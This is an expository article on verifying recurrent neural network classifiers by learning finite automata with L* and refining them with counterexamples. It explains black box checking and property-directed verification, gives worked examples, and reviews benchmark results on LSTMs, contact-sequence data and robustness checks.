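# Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks by Learning Automata and Refining Them with Counterexamples

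## Background: recurrent networks, automata and the two loops being combined

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its hidden state, a vector of real numbers, after each symbol. An RNN trained as a classifier accepts or rejects whole sequences, as a spam filter does when it reads a message word by word. Verifying such a network means establishing that it accepts only sequences that a written requirement permits. This must hold for sequences of every length, including those that no test set contains.

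Exact verification is impossible in general. Bollig proves in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether it accepts any sequence at all. The same question is easy to decide for finite automata. One can therefore learn a small automaton that imitates the network, check the automaton against the requirement, and run the network on any forbidden sequence the automaton accepts. If the network accepts the sequence too, the check has found a fault in the network; otherwise the automaton is wrong, and the sequence is used to correct it.

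The procedure combines two older loops from computer science. One is automata learning, in the form of Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L*. The other is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a technique for checking hardware and software designs too large to check in full detail.

### The network as an acceptor of words

An alphabet Σ is a finite set of symbols, a word is a finite sequence of symbols from it, and a language is a set of words. Σ* denotes the set of all words, including the empty word ε. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav define an RNN acceptor R over Σ as an update function g, an initial state h₀ and a classifier f. The update function g(h, x) takes the current hidden state h, a vector of d real numbers, and a vector x that encodes the next symbol, and returns the next hidden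 state. The usual encoding is one-hot, which gives each symbol its own coordinate. For the alphabet {a, b}, a becomes (1, 0) and b becomes (0, 1). The classifier f(h) maps every hidden state to accept or reject.

To classify the word ab, the network computes h₁ = g(h₀, a) and then h₂ = g(h₁, b), and accepts if f(h₂) = accept. If ĝ(h₀, w) stands for the hidden state after the whole of a word w, the language of the network is

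L(R) = { w ∈ Σ* : f(ĝ(h₀, w)) = accept }.

In the simplest architecture, the Elman network, g multiplies h and x by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function. GRUs and LSTMs, the gated architectures that practitioners use more often, have a more elaborate g but fit the same definition. If a network has several recurrent layers, h is the concatenation of their state vectors. The classifier is often a numerical score with a threshold. In Bollig's spam example, the user chooses the threshold to balance missed spam against lost mail. Changing the threshold can change L(R), so a verdict about the network is established only for the threshold used.

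Under this definition, the same word always leads to the same hidden state, so R is a deterministic state machine, possibly with infinitely many states.

### Finite automata and the inclusion check

Like a recurrent network, a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) updates its state with each symbol it reads, but its set of states Q is finite. It has a start state q₀, a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol, and a set F of accepting states. The automaton accepts a word if reading the word from q₀ ends in F. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly its words.

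The Myhill–Nerode theorem characterises the regular languages, and L* is based on it, as Fica and Otop explain in *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025). Two words u and v are equivalent for a language L if, for every continuation w, uw and vw are either both in L or both outside it. According to the theorem, L is regular exactly when this relation has finitely many classes, and the smallest DFA for L has one state per class. For example, no DFA recognises the language of words that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The prefixes a, aa, aaa and so on each need a different number of b's to complete them, so no two are equivalent and there are infinitely many classes. Bollig shows that RNNs can recognise every language that probabilistic finite automata recognise, which is a strictly larger class than the regular languages, so for some networks a DFA of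 any size is only an approximation.

The requirement takes the form of a specification automaton A, a DFA that accepts exactly the words that the network may accept. The network meets the requirement if L(R) ⊆ L(A). (A requirement that the network *must* accept certain words reduces to the same form if one exchanges accept and reject throughout.) Put a DFA H in the place of R, and the question becomes routine. The inclusion L(H) ⊆ L(A) fails exactly when some word lies in L(H) but outside L(A), and one can search for such a word directly. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues set out the standard construction in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (2026):

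1. Build the complement of A by exchanging its accepting and non-accepting states. It accepts exactly the forbidden words.
2. Build the product of H with this complement. Its states are pairs (q, p), one component from each automaton, and on each symbol both components move at once. A pair accepts if both of its components accept.
3. Search the product from its start pair. Any path to an accepting pair spells out a word that H accepts and A forbids. If the search reaches no accepting pair, the inclusion holds.

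The search takes time linear in the size of the product, which has at most |H| · |A| states. If A has missing transitions, it first needs an extra rejecting state to which they all lead. Otherwise, both A and its complement reject any word that reaches a missing transition, and the search overlooks the violation.

For example, let H have two states over {a, b}, an accepting start state q₀ and a rejecting state q₁. Either symbol leads from q₀ to q₁. From q₁, b leads back to q₁ and a leads to q₀. Suppose the requirement is that an accepted word contains at most one b. Its automaton A has the states p₀, p₁ and p₂, reached after no b, one b, and two or more b's respectively. Only p₂ rejects, so only p₂ accepts in the complement. The search starts at (q₀, p₀) and looks for (q₀, p₂), where H accepts and A rejects. Reading b leads to (q₁, p₁), a second b leads to (q₁, p₂), and a then leads to (q₀,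 p₂). The word bba is therefore a violation, and no shorter one exists.

### Learning an automaton with L*

L* constructs the DFA of an unknown regular language by putting two kinds of question to a teacher. A membership query asks whether a given word is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a hypothesis automaton H accepts exactly the language, and the teacher answers yes or gives a counterexample, a word on which H and the language differ. Weiss and colleagues use a trained network as the teacher. Membership queries are then trivial to answer by running the network on the word. Equivalence queries are hard, and implementations can only approximate them.

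The algorithm keeps its answers in an observation table. The rows belong to prefixes, the columns to suffixes, and a cell holds 1 if the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language and 0 if it is not. The upper part of the table holds a set S of prefixes that stand for states. The lower part holds every extension of these prefixes by one symbol. Mascherbauer and Aichernig give the following small table in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026):

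| Part | Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper (S) | ε | 1 | 0 |
| Upper (S) | a | 0 | 1 |
| Lower | b | 0 | 1 |
| Lower | aa | 1 | 0 |
| Lower | ab | 0 | 1 |

L* can build a hypothesis from the table only if the table is closed and consistent. It is closed if every row of the lower part also occurs in the upper part. A lower row without a match represents a state that S does not yet cover, so L* moves its prefix to the upper part. The table is consistent if, whenever two prefixes in S have equal rows, appending any symbol to both gives equal rows again. The table above meets both conditions. Each distinct row in the upper part becomes a state, here 10 and 01. The row of ε is the start state, and a state accepts if its cell under the suffix ε is 1. To find the transition from a state on a symbol, L* appends the symbol to the state's prefix and looks up the resulting row.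 For example, from the prefix a, the symbol a leads to the row of aa, which is 10, and the symbol b leads to the row of ab, which is 01. The result is the two-state automaton H of the previous example, built from the answers for just eight different words.

Now suppose that the network accepts exactly the words of L(H) that contain at most one b. Every cell of the table is still correct, because none of the eight words contains two b's. But the network rejects bba, which H accepts, so bba is a counterexample. L* adds bba and its prefixes b and bb to S, and fills in the new cells with membership queries. The table is now inconsistent, because the prefixes a and b share the row 01, but ab has the row 01 and bb has the row 00. These last two rows differ in the column for the suffix a, so the suffix ba separates a from b. The network accepts aba and rejects bba. L* therefore adds ba as a third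 column.

With three columns, the prefix ba has the row 100, which no prefix in S shares, so one more repair moves ba into S. After a single counterexample, the hypothesis has grown from two states to five, one for each of the rows 101, 011, 010, 000 and 100, and it accepts exactly the network's language.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig restate Angluin's guarantee for this procedure and prove it about executable code in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step by machine. They show that if the target language is regular and every counterexample is genuine, L* terminates, and its DFA is never larger than the smallest DFA for the language. Guaranteeing that the DFA is correct also requires a teacher that answers yes only to correct hypotheses. L* terminates because each genuine counterexample forces at least one new state, and the number of distinct rows can never exceed the number of Myhill–Nerode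 classes. If the smallest DFA has n states, L* therefore needs at most n − 1 counterexamples. According to Fica and Otop, the running time is polynomial in n and in the total length of the counterexamples.

Only some of these guarantees hold when the teacher is a network. Counterexamples are genuine if each one is checked by running it on the network. But L(R) may not be regular, and then the termination argument no longer applies. A yes to an equivalence query may also be wrong. The hypothesis is then a smallest DFA that agrees with every answer in the table, but its classification of words outside the table is a guess.

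### Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement

CEGAR comes from model checking, which automatically and exhaustively checks a system's state graph against a property. The graph can be too large to check directly, since a circuit with 500 one-bit registers has up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues merge the concrete states into far fewer abstract states, check the smaller model, and split abstract states only where merging produced a counterexample that the real system doesn't have.

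An abstract state is initial if at least one of the concrete states merged into it is initial, and one abstract state has a transition to another if at least one concrete state in the first has a transition into the second. The abstract model is therefore an over-approximation, which keeps every run of the real system and may add runs that the system lacks. If all runs of the abstract model behave as a property requires, then so do all runs of the system, provided that merged states agree on the basic facts the property mentions. The answer "satisfied" is therefore sound and needs no further test.

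A violation in the abstract model, however, may not occur in the original system. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow, and the property that red always comes round again. Merging green and yellow into one state, "go", gives that state a transition to itself, because green leads to yellow. The abstract model can therefore go from red to "go" and stay there for ever, which violates the property. The real light has no such run, so the violation is a spurious counterexample, caused by the merging.

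To check whether an abstract run is spurious, the method replays it on the concrete system. It starts from the initial concrete states inside the first abstract state, computes all their successors, keeps those inside the second abstract state, and continues along the run. If no states remain at some step, the run is spurious. In one example, twelve concrete states are merged into four groups of three. The replay keeps {1, 2, 3}, then {4, 5, 6}, then only {9} out of {7, 8, 9}, and then nothing. This happens because state 9 is reachable but has no successor in the fourth group, while state 7 has one but is unreachable. Merging them produced an abstract state that was both reachable and connected to the fourth group. The refinement therefore splits that state to separate 7 from 9, and the check starts again.

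Finding the coarsest split that removes the false run is NP-hard, so Clarke and colleagues use a polynomial-time heuristic. Their loop always ends, because the system is finite and each split leaves at least one concrete state in every part. In three refinement steps, it found a previously unknown bug in a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers, which two leading model checkers of the day had failed to verify.

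In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided up a network's hidden states in a similar way, using a method that Weiss and colleagues summarise. They split each dimension of the hidden state into q equal intervals and explored the resulting boxes breadth-first, starting with the box that contains h₀. A single sampled hidden state determined where each box leads and whether it accepts. Two hidden states in the same box may lead to different boxes, but the extracted DFA records only one of these moves, so it is not an over-approximation. The number of boxes also grows as q to the power of the dimension. With q = 2, there are 256 boxes for the 8 hidden values of the original demonstration and about 10³⁰ for 100 hidden values. Because q stayed fixed throughout an extraction, the method could not detect that the boxes were too coarse. Users ran it with several values of q and picked the best DFA by a rule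 of thumb.

### Black box checking

Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis had already combined learning and model checking in *Black Box Checking* (1999). They consider a customer who must test a system, such as a telephone switch, without access to its design. They point out that learning a complete model before checking it can waste a great deal of effort. If the property is that a certain error signal never occurs, there is no reason to reconstruct the whole machine before looking for the signal. Their procedure therefore runs the model checker on every hypothesis during learning.

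In each round, L* proposes a hypothesis H, and the procedure builds the product of H with an automaton for the forbidden behaviour. For properties of finite words, this automaton is the complement of A. If the product accepts a word, the procedure runs the system on it. If the system also shows the forbidden behaviour, the procedure reports an error and stops. Otherwise, H and the system differ on that word, and L* receives it as a counterexample. If the product accepts nothing, H satisfies the property, and the procedure compares H with the system using a conformance test, a finite set of words that exposes any difference as long as the system has at most k states. The procedure starts with k equal to the size of H and raises it step by step to n, an upper bound on the size of the system that the tester must know in advance. Any mismatch also goes to L* as a counterexample. The procedure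 reports that the property holds only after the test for n has passed.

The overall loop resembles CEGAR, including the way it refines the model. A spurious counterexample splits an abstract state in CEGAR, while in L* it leads to a new suffix that splits a row, as the suffix ba separated the prefixes a and b above. However, CEGAR uses an over-approximation that contains all behaviour of the system, so if nothing in the abstraction violates the property, nothing in the system does either. Building that abstraction requires access to the system's transitions. L* generalises from finitely many observed words, so its hypothesis can accept words that the network rejects and reject words that it accepts. The network may therefore violate a property even when the hypothesis satisfies it.

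- *H accepts too much.* Then the check may report a violation that the network does not commit. The two-state automaton above accepts bba, while the network of the example rejects it.
- *H accepts too little.* Then the check may report success although the network violates the requirement. Let the requirement be that no accepted word ends in b. The two-state automaton satisfies it. But the table never contained the word bb, so a network that accepts bb could have produced exactly the same table, the same hypothesis and the same favourable result.

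Both answers must therefore be checked against the system. A reported violation is one word, and a single run of the network on that word shows conclusively whether the violation is real. But a report of success concerns all the infinitely many words that H rejects, so no single run can confirm it.

Peled and colleagues quantify this inequality for finite systems. With p symbols in the alphabet, a system of l states and an assumed bound of n states, confirming that the property holds takes time on the order of l³ · p^(n − l + 1). For two symbols, five actual states and a bound of 25, the exponential factor alone is 2²¹, about two million. This factor arises because the system could work like a combination lock and misbehave only after one particular sequence of n − 1 symbols, so a tester who skips any sequence cannot rule out an error. They regard such machines as pathological, and prove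 that in almost all randomly generated machines, a test of polynomial length reveals an error if there is one.

Checking every hypothesis helps when the system violates its specification. Pellen and colleagues tested this on 77 models of real protocol implementations and embedded controllers. Where the full model could be learned, black box checking found violations with 3% of the queries needed when checking only the final model. It also found many violations where learning could not finish, including 96% of those in a demanding set of industrial benchmarks from 2019. These systems are finite-state machines, so the percentages don't predict results for neural networks. Pellen and colleagues also added a monitor that compares each query with the specification as soon as the answer arrives. In the example above, if accepted words were required to have even length, such a monitor would report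 a violation while L* was still filling the table, because the network accepts aba.

An RNN meets most of the conditions that Peled and colleagues place on a black box. It is deterministic, its alphabet is known, and it can be reset at any time by restarting from h₀. It lacks the bound n, since its hidden states are vectors of real numbers. For systems without a known bound, Peled and colleagues propose running the procedure for as long as time permits. Any violation found in that time is real. If none appears, either the system is correct, or the system and its smallest counterexample are both larger than a limit that depends on how long the test ran.

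## Running the loop: learn, check against the property, test the violation on the network

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, adapt black box checking to recurrent networks and call the result property-directed verification (PDV). Peled and colleagues confirm a property with a conformance test that needs a bound on the number of states, and no such bound is known for a network. PDV instead compares the hypothesis with the network on randomly drawn words, and otherwise follows the same loop as black box checking.

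The user has to supply the specification automaton A. If A encodes the wrong requirement, the verdict doesn't show whether the network meets the intended one, even when every later step works.

### Stating the property as an inclusion

A requirement could in principle specify the network's language completely, as L(R) = L(A). A network can meet it only if L(R) is regular, which Khmelnitsky and colleagues expect to be rare in practice. Often nobody could write such a requirement anyway. Bollig remarks that if we could define exactly which pictures show a dog, we would probably not need a neural network to recognise them. People can write partial requirements instead, and an inclusion is enough for these.

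The simplest kind of property specifies words that the network must reject. Let N be a DFA that accepts these words. Swapping the accepting and rejecting states of N gives A, so L(R) ⊆ L(A) means that the network accepts no word in L(N). The user rarely has to build N by hand, since standard tools compile regular expressions and temporal-logic formulas over finite words into DFAs.

Suppose a network should recognise valid XML documents over a fixed set of tags. Tags can nest to any depth, so the valid documents do not form a regular language and no DFA can express the full requirement. A DFA can express the weaker requirement that every opening tag has a closing tag of the same name somewhere after it. The sequence `<book><author></author><author></book>` violates this requirement because the second `<author>` is never closed. The sequence `<book><author><author></author></book>` is not valid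 XML either, but it satisfies the requirement because its single `</author>` comes after both opening `<author>` tags. The automaton needs one bit of memory per tag name. An opening tag sets the bit, a closing tag clears it, and the automaton accepts if every bit is clear at the end. Two tag names therefore require four states, and ten require 1,024. A network that passes this check may still accept badly nested documents.

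A requirement can also specify words that the network must accept. If P is a DFA for these words, the requirement is L(P) ⊆ L(R), but the procedure needs the network on the left side of the inclusion. The requirement holds exactly when every word that the network rejects is outside L(P), so one can invert the network's output, use the complement of P as A, and run the same procedure. Any violation it reports is a word in L(P) that the original network rejects. The procedure also works for networks with more than two classes if one checks a single class against all the others.

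Robustness is a requirement of this second kind. Take a regular set L of words that the network accepts, often just one word, and a distance between words. The neighbourhood of radius r is

N_r(L) = { w′ : dist(w, w′) ≤ r for some w ∈ L },

and the network is robust around L if N_r(L) ⊆ L(R). A word in the neighbourhood that the network rejects is an adversarial example. If the network rejects the words of L in the first place, the requirement becomes that it accepts nothing in N_r(L). Two common distances are the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two words of equal length differ, and the Levenshtein or edit distance, which counts the substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn one word into the other. For both, the neighbourhood of a regular set is again regular, so a DFA can describe it.

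That DFA can have far fewer states than the neighbourhood has words. For the Hamming neighbourhood of a single word, it only has to track how many symbols it has read and how many of them differed. For a word of 50 symbols over {a, b} and r = 5, the DFA needs at most 307 states, while the neighbourhood contains about 2.4 million words. For a word of 500 symbols, the figures are about 3,000 states and 2.6 × 10¹¹ words.

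The distance must suit the task. Suppose the correct language is all words without bb. Substituting one letter turns bab into bbb, so a correct network has to change its answer. A check for robustness under the Hamming distance would report this correct behaviour as a fault.

### The procedure beside two simpler ones

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compare PDV with two more obvious methods. Statistical model checking (SMC) learns no automaton. It draws random words, runs both the network and A on each, and stops as soon as the network accepts a word that A rejects. If a preset number of words produces no violation, SMC reports that the property holds. A violation found this way is certain. A report that the property holds carries a PAC guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the words that violate the property have total probability below ε under the distribution from which SMC draws.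 (In this section ε denotes this error bound, not the empty word.) SMC draws each word without using what earlier words showed about the network.

Automaton abstraction and model checking (AAMC) first extracts a complete approximating automaton from the network, for instance by the method of Weiss and colleagues, and then checks it against A once. It doesn't test the result on the network, so the result is uncertain whether AAMC finds that the property holds or that it is violated. AAMC also wastes the effort that Peled and colleagues set out to save.

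PDV interleaves learning and checking:

1. L* puts membership queries to the network until its table is closed and consistent, and proposes a hypothesis H.
2. A product search looks for a word w that H accepts and A forbids.
3. If the search finds such a word, PDV runs the network on it. If the network accepts w, PDV reports w as a counterexample and stops. If the network rejects w, L* receives w as a correction and the procedure returns to step 1.
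4. If the search finds nothing, PDV draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and H rejects. If it finds one, L* receives it as a correction and the procedure returns to step 1. Otherwise PDV reports "property satisfied" and stops.

Each round therefore ends in one of four ways:

| H against A | Test on the network | What PDV does | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| H accepts a forbidden word w | The network accepts w | Stops and reports w | The network violates the property |
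| H accepts a forbidden word w | The network rejects w | Corrects H with w | The counterexample was spurious |
| H satisfies the property | The network accepts a sampled word that H rejects | Corrects H with that word | H was too small a language |
| H satisfies the property | No sampled word shows this | Stops and reports "satisfied" | Violations are probably rare |

The guarantee for the last row follows from steps 2 and 4. The search in step 2 establishes, without any statistics, that L(H) ⊆ L(A), so any word that the network accepts but A rejects lies outside L(H). The sampling in step 4 establishes, with probability at least 1 − γ, that the words in L(R) but outside L(H) have total probability below ε. These words include all the violations, so the same bound applies to the violations.

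Step 4 is weaker than the equivalence query of L*, since it ignores words that H accepts and the network rejects. Such words do no harm to a favourable verdict. H only has to fit between the network and the specification,

L(R) ⊆ L(H) ⊆ L(A),

and it can describe the network badly and still do so. If the network rejects nearly everything, for example, an H equal to A is enough. This is one reason why PDV can finish with much smaller automata than a method that first tries to reproduce the network. Khmelnitsky and colleagues do not promise that PDV finishes at all, and their correctness theorem covers only the runs that do.

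### A worked run

Let the alphabet be {a, b} and let the specification be "no bb", so that A accepts exactly the words that do not contain bb. Suppose the network has learned this rule with one defect. It also accepts a word that contains bb if aa occurs somewhere after the last bb. So it rejects bb, bba and bbab, but accepts bbaa.

In the first round, L* begins with the empty word as its only prefix and suffix. The network accepts the empty word, a and b, so all three rows are equal and the hypothesis has a single state that accepts every word. The product search returns bb, the shortest word that this hypothesis accepts and A forbids. The network rejects bb, so the counterexample is spurious.

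**Second round.** L* adds b and bb to the upper part of the table. The empty word and b now have the same row, but appending b to each gives b, which the network accepts, and bb, which it rejects. This inconsistency adds the suffix b as a column:

| Part | Prefix | Suffix: empty word | Suffix b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | empty word | 1 | 1 |
| Upper | b | 1 | 0 |
| Upper | bb | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | a | 1 | 1 |
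| Lower | ba | 1 | 1 |
| Lower | bba | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | bbb | 0 | 0 |

The table is closed and consistent, and gives an automaton with three states: one for "the last symbol was not b", one for "the last symbol was b", and a rejecting state that no symbol leads out of. This automaton is the same as the specification, so the product search finds no violation. AAMC would report success if its extraction ended here. PDV goes on to sample words. Suppose one of them is bbaa, which the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects.

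**Third round.** L* adds bba and bbaa to the upper part. The prefixes bb and bba share the row 00, but appending a gives bba, which the network rejects, and bbaa, which it accepts. The suffix a therefore becomes a third column and separates them. The result has four states, which the following table names by their rows, in the column order empty word, b, a:

| State | First reached by | After a | After b | Accepts |
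|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | empty word | 111 | 101 | yes |
| 101 | b | 111 | 000 | yes |
| 000 | bb | 001 | 000 | no |
| 001 | bba | 111 | 000 | no |

This automaton accepts exactly the network's language. The product search now returns bbaa, the shortest forbidden word that the automaton accepts. The network also accepts bbaa, so PDV reports a real violation. The final table holds the network's outputs for 23 different words.

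The third round was unnecessary. When sampling found bbaa, it had already found a word that the network accepts and A forbids. The published procedure passes every sampled mismatch to L* without checking it against A, although the check takes only one run of a small automaton. Anyone who implements the loop can add this check and report such a word at once. Without the check, L* records bbaa in its table as accepted, so every later hypothesis accepts it and violates the property. The run can then end only with a counterexample or a timeout. Continuing the loop sometimes helps, because a sampled word may be very long and the product search may find a shorter violation.

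The saving from reporting early may be modest. In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, an earlier report on the 77 protocol and controller models, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) put it at about 5% of the queries. But their monitor checked only the learner's own queries against the specification. They left checking the test words, where bbaa was found, to future work.

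The favourable verdict in this example depended on sampling in the second round. If no sampled word had exposed the defect, PDV would have reported "satisfied" for a faulty network. The defect is easy to find here because one in sixteen words of length four shows it. If the network accepted again only after twenty a's in a row, just one of the roughly four million words of length 22 would show the defect.

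### Tests on networks trained from random automata

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared the three procedures on LSTM networks whose correct language they knew. For each network, they generated a random DFA with at most 30 states over five letters, sampled words from it, and trained the network on them. For a DFA with |Q| states, the network had 1 + |Q|/10 layers and a hidden dimension of 20|Q|, so the largest had four layers with 600 hidden values each. If accuracy on the training set did not exceed 95%, they started again. They made up to five specifications from each DFA by turning some of its rejecting states into accepting ones. This produced 30 networks and 138 specifications. Each procedure had ten minutes per specification, with ε = γ = 5 · 10⁻⁴.

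| Procedure | Average time | Specifications with a mistake found | Average counterexample length | Average membership queries | Average states of final automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDV | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 | 26 |
| SMC | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 | – |
| AAMC | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 | 319 |

PDV and AAMC give the clearest comparison because both use L* and differ mainly in when they check against the specification. PDV needed less than a hundredth of the queries and found more than three times as many mistakes. AAMC's average of 444 seconds, under a limit of 600, suggests that many of its runs timed out. The languages the networks were trained on need no more than 30 states, compared with AAMC's 319. The trained networks evidently deviate from those languages in many small ways, and AAMC tries to reproduce all of them.

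PDV was more than four times as fast as SMC, and its counterexamples were about a tenth as long, which makes them far easier to interpret. But SMC found mistakes for 13 more specifications, so PDV missed an existing violation in at least 13 cases. PDV's guarantee permits such misses, because it allows violations of total probability below ε and, with probability γ, more than that. Plain random testing is therefore still worth running for a user who only wants to know whether a network has any fault.

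Part of PDV's advantage over SMC in the number of queries comes from the formula for the number of test words, not from the automaton. For PDV and AAMC, Khmelnitsky and colleagues used a formula that gives about 17,000 words in the first test at these settings, while the formula they state for SMC gives about 17 million. The number of mistakes PDV found also varied with how the words were sampled, from 30 to 109 in a separate comparison of three sampling methods.

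Each specification permits everything that the original random DFA accepts, so a perfectly trained network would satisfy all 138, and every violation is a training error. SMC alone found violations of 88% of the specifications, so at most 16 can have held. The experiment therefore measures how quickly the procedures find errors in faulty networks and gives little evidence about how they behave on correct ones.

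### Contact sequences

A second experiment used records of real encounters between people in schools, workplaces, households, a hospital and a conference. A contact sequence is a list of people along which an infection could have travelled. If Ana meets Ben at nine and Ben meets Carl at ten, then Ana, Ben, Carl is a contact sequence, but Carl, Ben, Ana is not. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained one network on each of seven data sets to tell valid sequences from invalid ones, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy on test data. The specification ignored the times, so a sequence violated it only if it had a step between two people who never met.

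All seven networks violated the property. PDV found a counterexample of length two for each network, taking 0.41 seconds on average and using a hypothesis with just two states. AAMC also found counterexamples of length two, but it took 656 seconds on average and built automata with 36 to 328 states. SMC took 0.48 seconds, about as long as PDV. Its counterexamples had an average length of 13, mostly because one had 71 symbols; the other six had between two and seven.

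These results show that a network with 99% test accuracy can still make elementary errors. A counterexample of two people identifies a pair whom the network wrongly treats as connected. The valid sequences in the training data had 5 to 15 people, so a sequence of two is outside the training range, but it still violates the specification, which covers words of every length. A user who cares only about sequences of 5 to 15 people can exclude other lengths from the check by making A accept every word of those lengths. The specification also does not check the order of the meetings, which is the harder part of the task. A larger DFA could have checked it, because the record of meetings is finite and the automaton would only need to store the current person and the earliest time at which the infection could have reached that person.

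The experiment is an easy test of the loop. Every correction adds at least one state to the hypothesis, so a final hypothesis with two states was corrected at most once. The violations were so easy to find that the loop did hardly any refinement.

### Robustness

To test robustness, Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained networks on four languages. Two were artificial, one made up of the words of even length over {a, b} and the other of the words that begin and end with c and have only a's and b's in between. The other two came from the alternating-bit communication protocol and an e-commerce website. The researchers added to each language a letter "dummy" that changes nothing, and measured distance by the number of dummies inserted. For each language they took 100 accepted and 100 rejected words, mostly between 50 and 500 symbols long, and checked neighbourhoods of radius one to five with ε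 = γ = 0.01.

They compared PDV with two forms of random testing. One modifies the word at random within the permitted distance, and the other builds the neighbourhood automaton and samples from it. On the two artificial languages, PDV took 15.70 seconds on average, compared with 24.04 for random modification and 32.5 for sampling. On the protocol and the website, PDV usually took 10 to 20 seconds regardless of word length, while the time for both forms of testing grew in proportion to word length. Testing was faster on short words, where it can cover most of the neighbourhood.

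The difference for long words arises because random testing has to run the network on every word it tries, and each run takes longer as the words grow. Once L* has learned a good small automaton for the network, the product search covers the whole neighbourhood at once, even if it contains 10¹¹ words.

All the networks in this experiment had 100% accuracy, and all three methods declared every network robust. In each language, the permitted changes also preserve the correct answer. For example, substituting letters does not change a word's length, so it cannot make an even length odd. The timings therefore show how quickly each method declares a network robust in easy cases, but not how reliably it finds adversarial examples.

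The guarantee can be meaningless for robustness if the distribution is poorly chosen. Khmelnitsky and colleagues count a network as robust up to ε if the adversarial examples have total probability below ε. If words are drawn from all of Σ*, with a and b equally likely, the entire neighbourhood of radius five around a 50-symbol word has a probability of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A network that misclassified every word in that neighbourhood would still count as robust for ε = 0.01. The guarantee is informative only if the sampled words come from the neighbourhood, as they do in the two testing methods, so readers of such a robustness certificate should check which distribution was used.

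### Faulty flows: from one violation to a family

SMC returns isolated words, while PDV also returns an automaton whose loops can show that a violation belongs to a pattern. In one of the networks trained from random automata, PDV found the violation abcee. The hypothesis automaton contained a loop that reads abce, which suggested that repeating the loop would produce more violations. Khmelnitsky and colleagues ran the network on (abce)ⁿe for every n from 1 to 100, and it accepted all 100 words, all of which the specification forbade. They call such a pattern a faulty flow.

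They automated the search as follows:

1. Build the product of H and A, so that each state records where both automata are.
2. Split the counterexample w into a beginning w₁ and an end w₂, in every possible way. For each split, look for loops ℓ that start and end at the product state to which w₁ leads.
3. For each loop, run the network on w₁ℓⁿw₂ for n from 1 to 100. If more than 20 of these words are violations, report a faulty flow.

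In the worked example, the procedure starts from w = bbaa. After the whole word, H is back in its start state and A is in its rejecting state. Reading bbaa again leads to the same pair of states, so bbaa is a loop at the end of the counterexample. It gives the family (bbaa)ⁿ, and the network accepts every word in this family although the specification forbids them all. Two shorter loops are more informative. After bb, the symbol b is a loop, which gives bbaa, bbbaa, bbbbaa and so on, so a longer run of b's makes no difference. After bbaa, the symbol a is a loop, which gives bbaaa, bbaaaa and so on, so further a's after aa do not make the network reject again. Together, the families suggest that aa is the trigger.

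For networks trained from random automata, the search found faulty flows for 81 of PDV's 109 counterexamples. Each family has to be tested on the network because a loop in H is only a conjecture about the network's behaviour. H returns to the same state after each repetition, while the network's hidden state may drift and eventually lead to a different answer. The threshold of 20 allows for this drift, but it also means that a reported flow may fail for most values of n. Even 100 successful repetitions do not prove that the pattern continues forever. Some flows are trivial, such as those that append symbols with no effect.

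A faulty flow covers only the variations on one counterexample. In the worked example, the violations are all the words in which aa follows the last bb, and (bbaa)ⁿ covers only a small part of them. For ordinary software, *Automata Models for Effective Bug Pattern Description* (Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) describes how to look for an automaton that covers every failure. The automaton must accept all failing tests and reject all passing ones, but it may accept or reject sequences that the system cannot execute, depending on which keeps it small. If an online shop crashes when a product is added twice and then removed, the automaton can describe just these three steps and leave out the login and checkout that surround them in every real test. The same freedom would help with a network whose inputs always start and end in a fixed way, such as with the opening and closing tags of a document.

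### What the benchmarks leave open, and later use

The largest of these experiments used regular languages over a five-letter alphabet, with specifications derived from the training language. Each of these choices favours the procedure. A network trained on a regular language is likely to resemble some DFA, but one trained on natural language or program code may not resemble any DFA of manageable size. L* adds one row per letter to its table for every new prefix, so a vocabulary of 10,000 words would add 10,000 rows each time instead of five. Real specifications come from people who do not know what language the network has learned, so they may be much simpler than that language or concern a part of it that sampling rarely reaches.

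All the measurements of PDV above come from the group that designed it. The nearest independent evidence is a study by Pellen and colleagues, who ran essentially the same loop on finite-state models of real software. On part of their benchmarks, they compared it with model-based testing, which derives tests from the specification without learning a model of the system. The loop found every violation in every repetition, with 260 queries on average. The testing tool found violations of only about 70% of the violated properties, and needed 1,498 tests on average for the violations it found. For one industrial controller with 3,966 states, hypotheses averaging 29 states were enough to expose violations of five of its 17 properties.

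This confirms that a small and incomplete hypothesis can be enough to find a fault. The two studies give opposite results on whether learning finds more faults than testing, since random testing found more than PDV on the LSTMs. The kind of fault probably explains the difference. When a network has many scattered training errors, random words soon hit a violation. A fault in a protocol implementation may appear only after a particular sequence of messages, and a model of the system's states helps to reach it.

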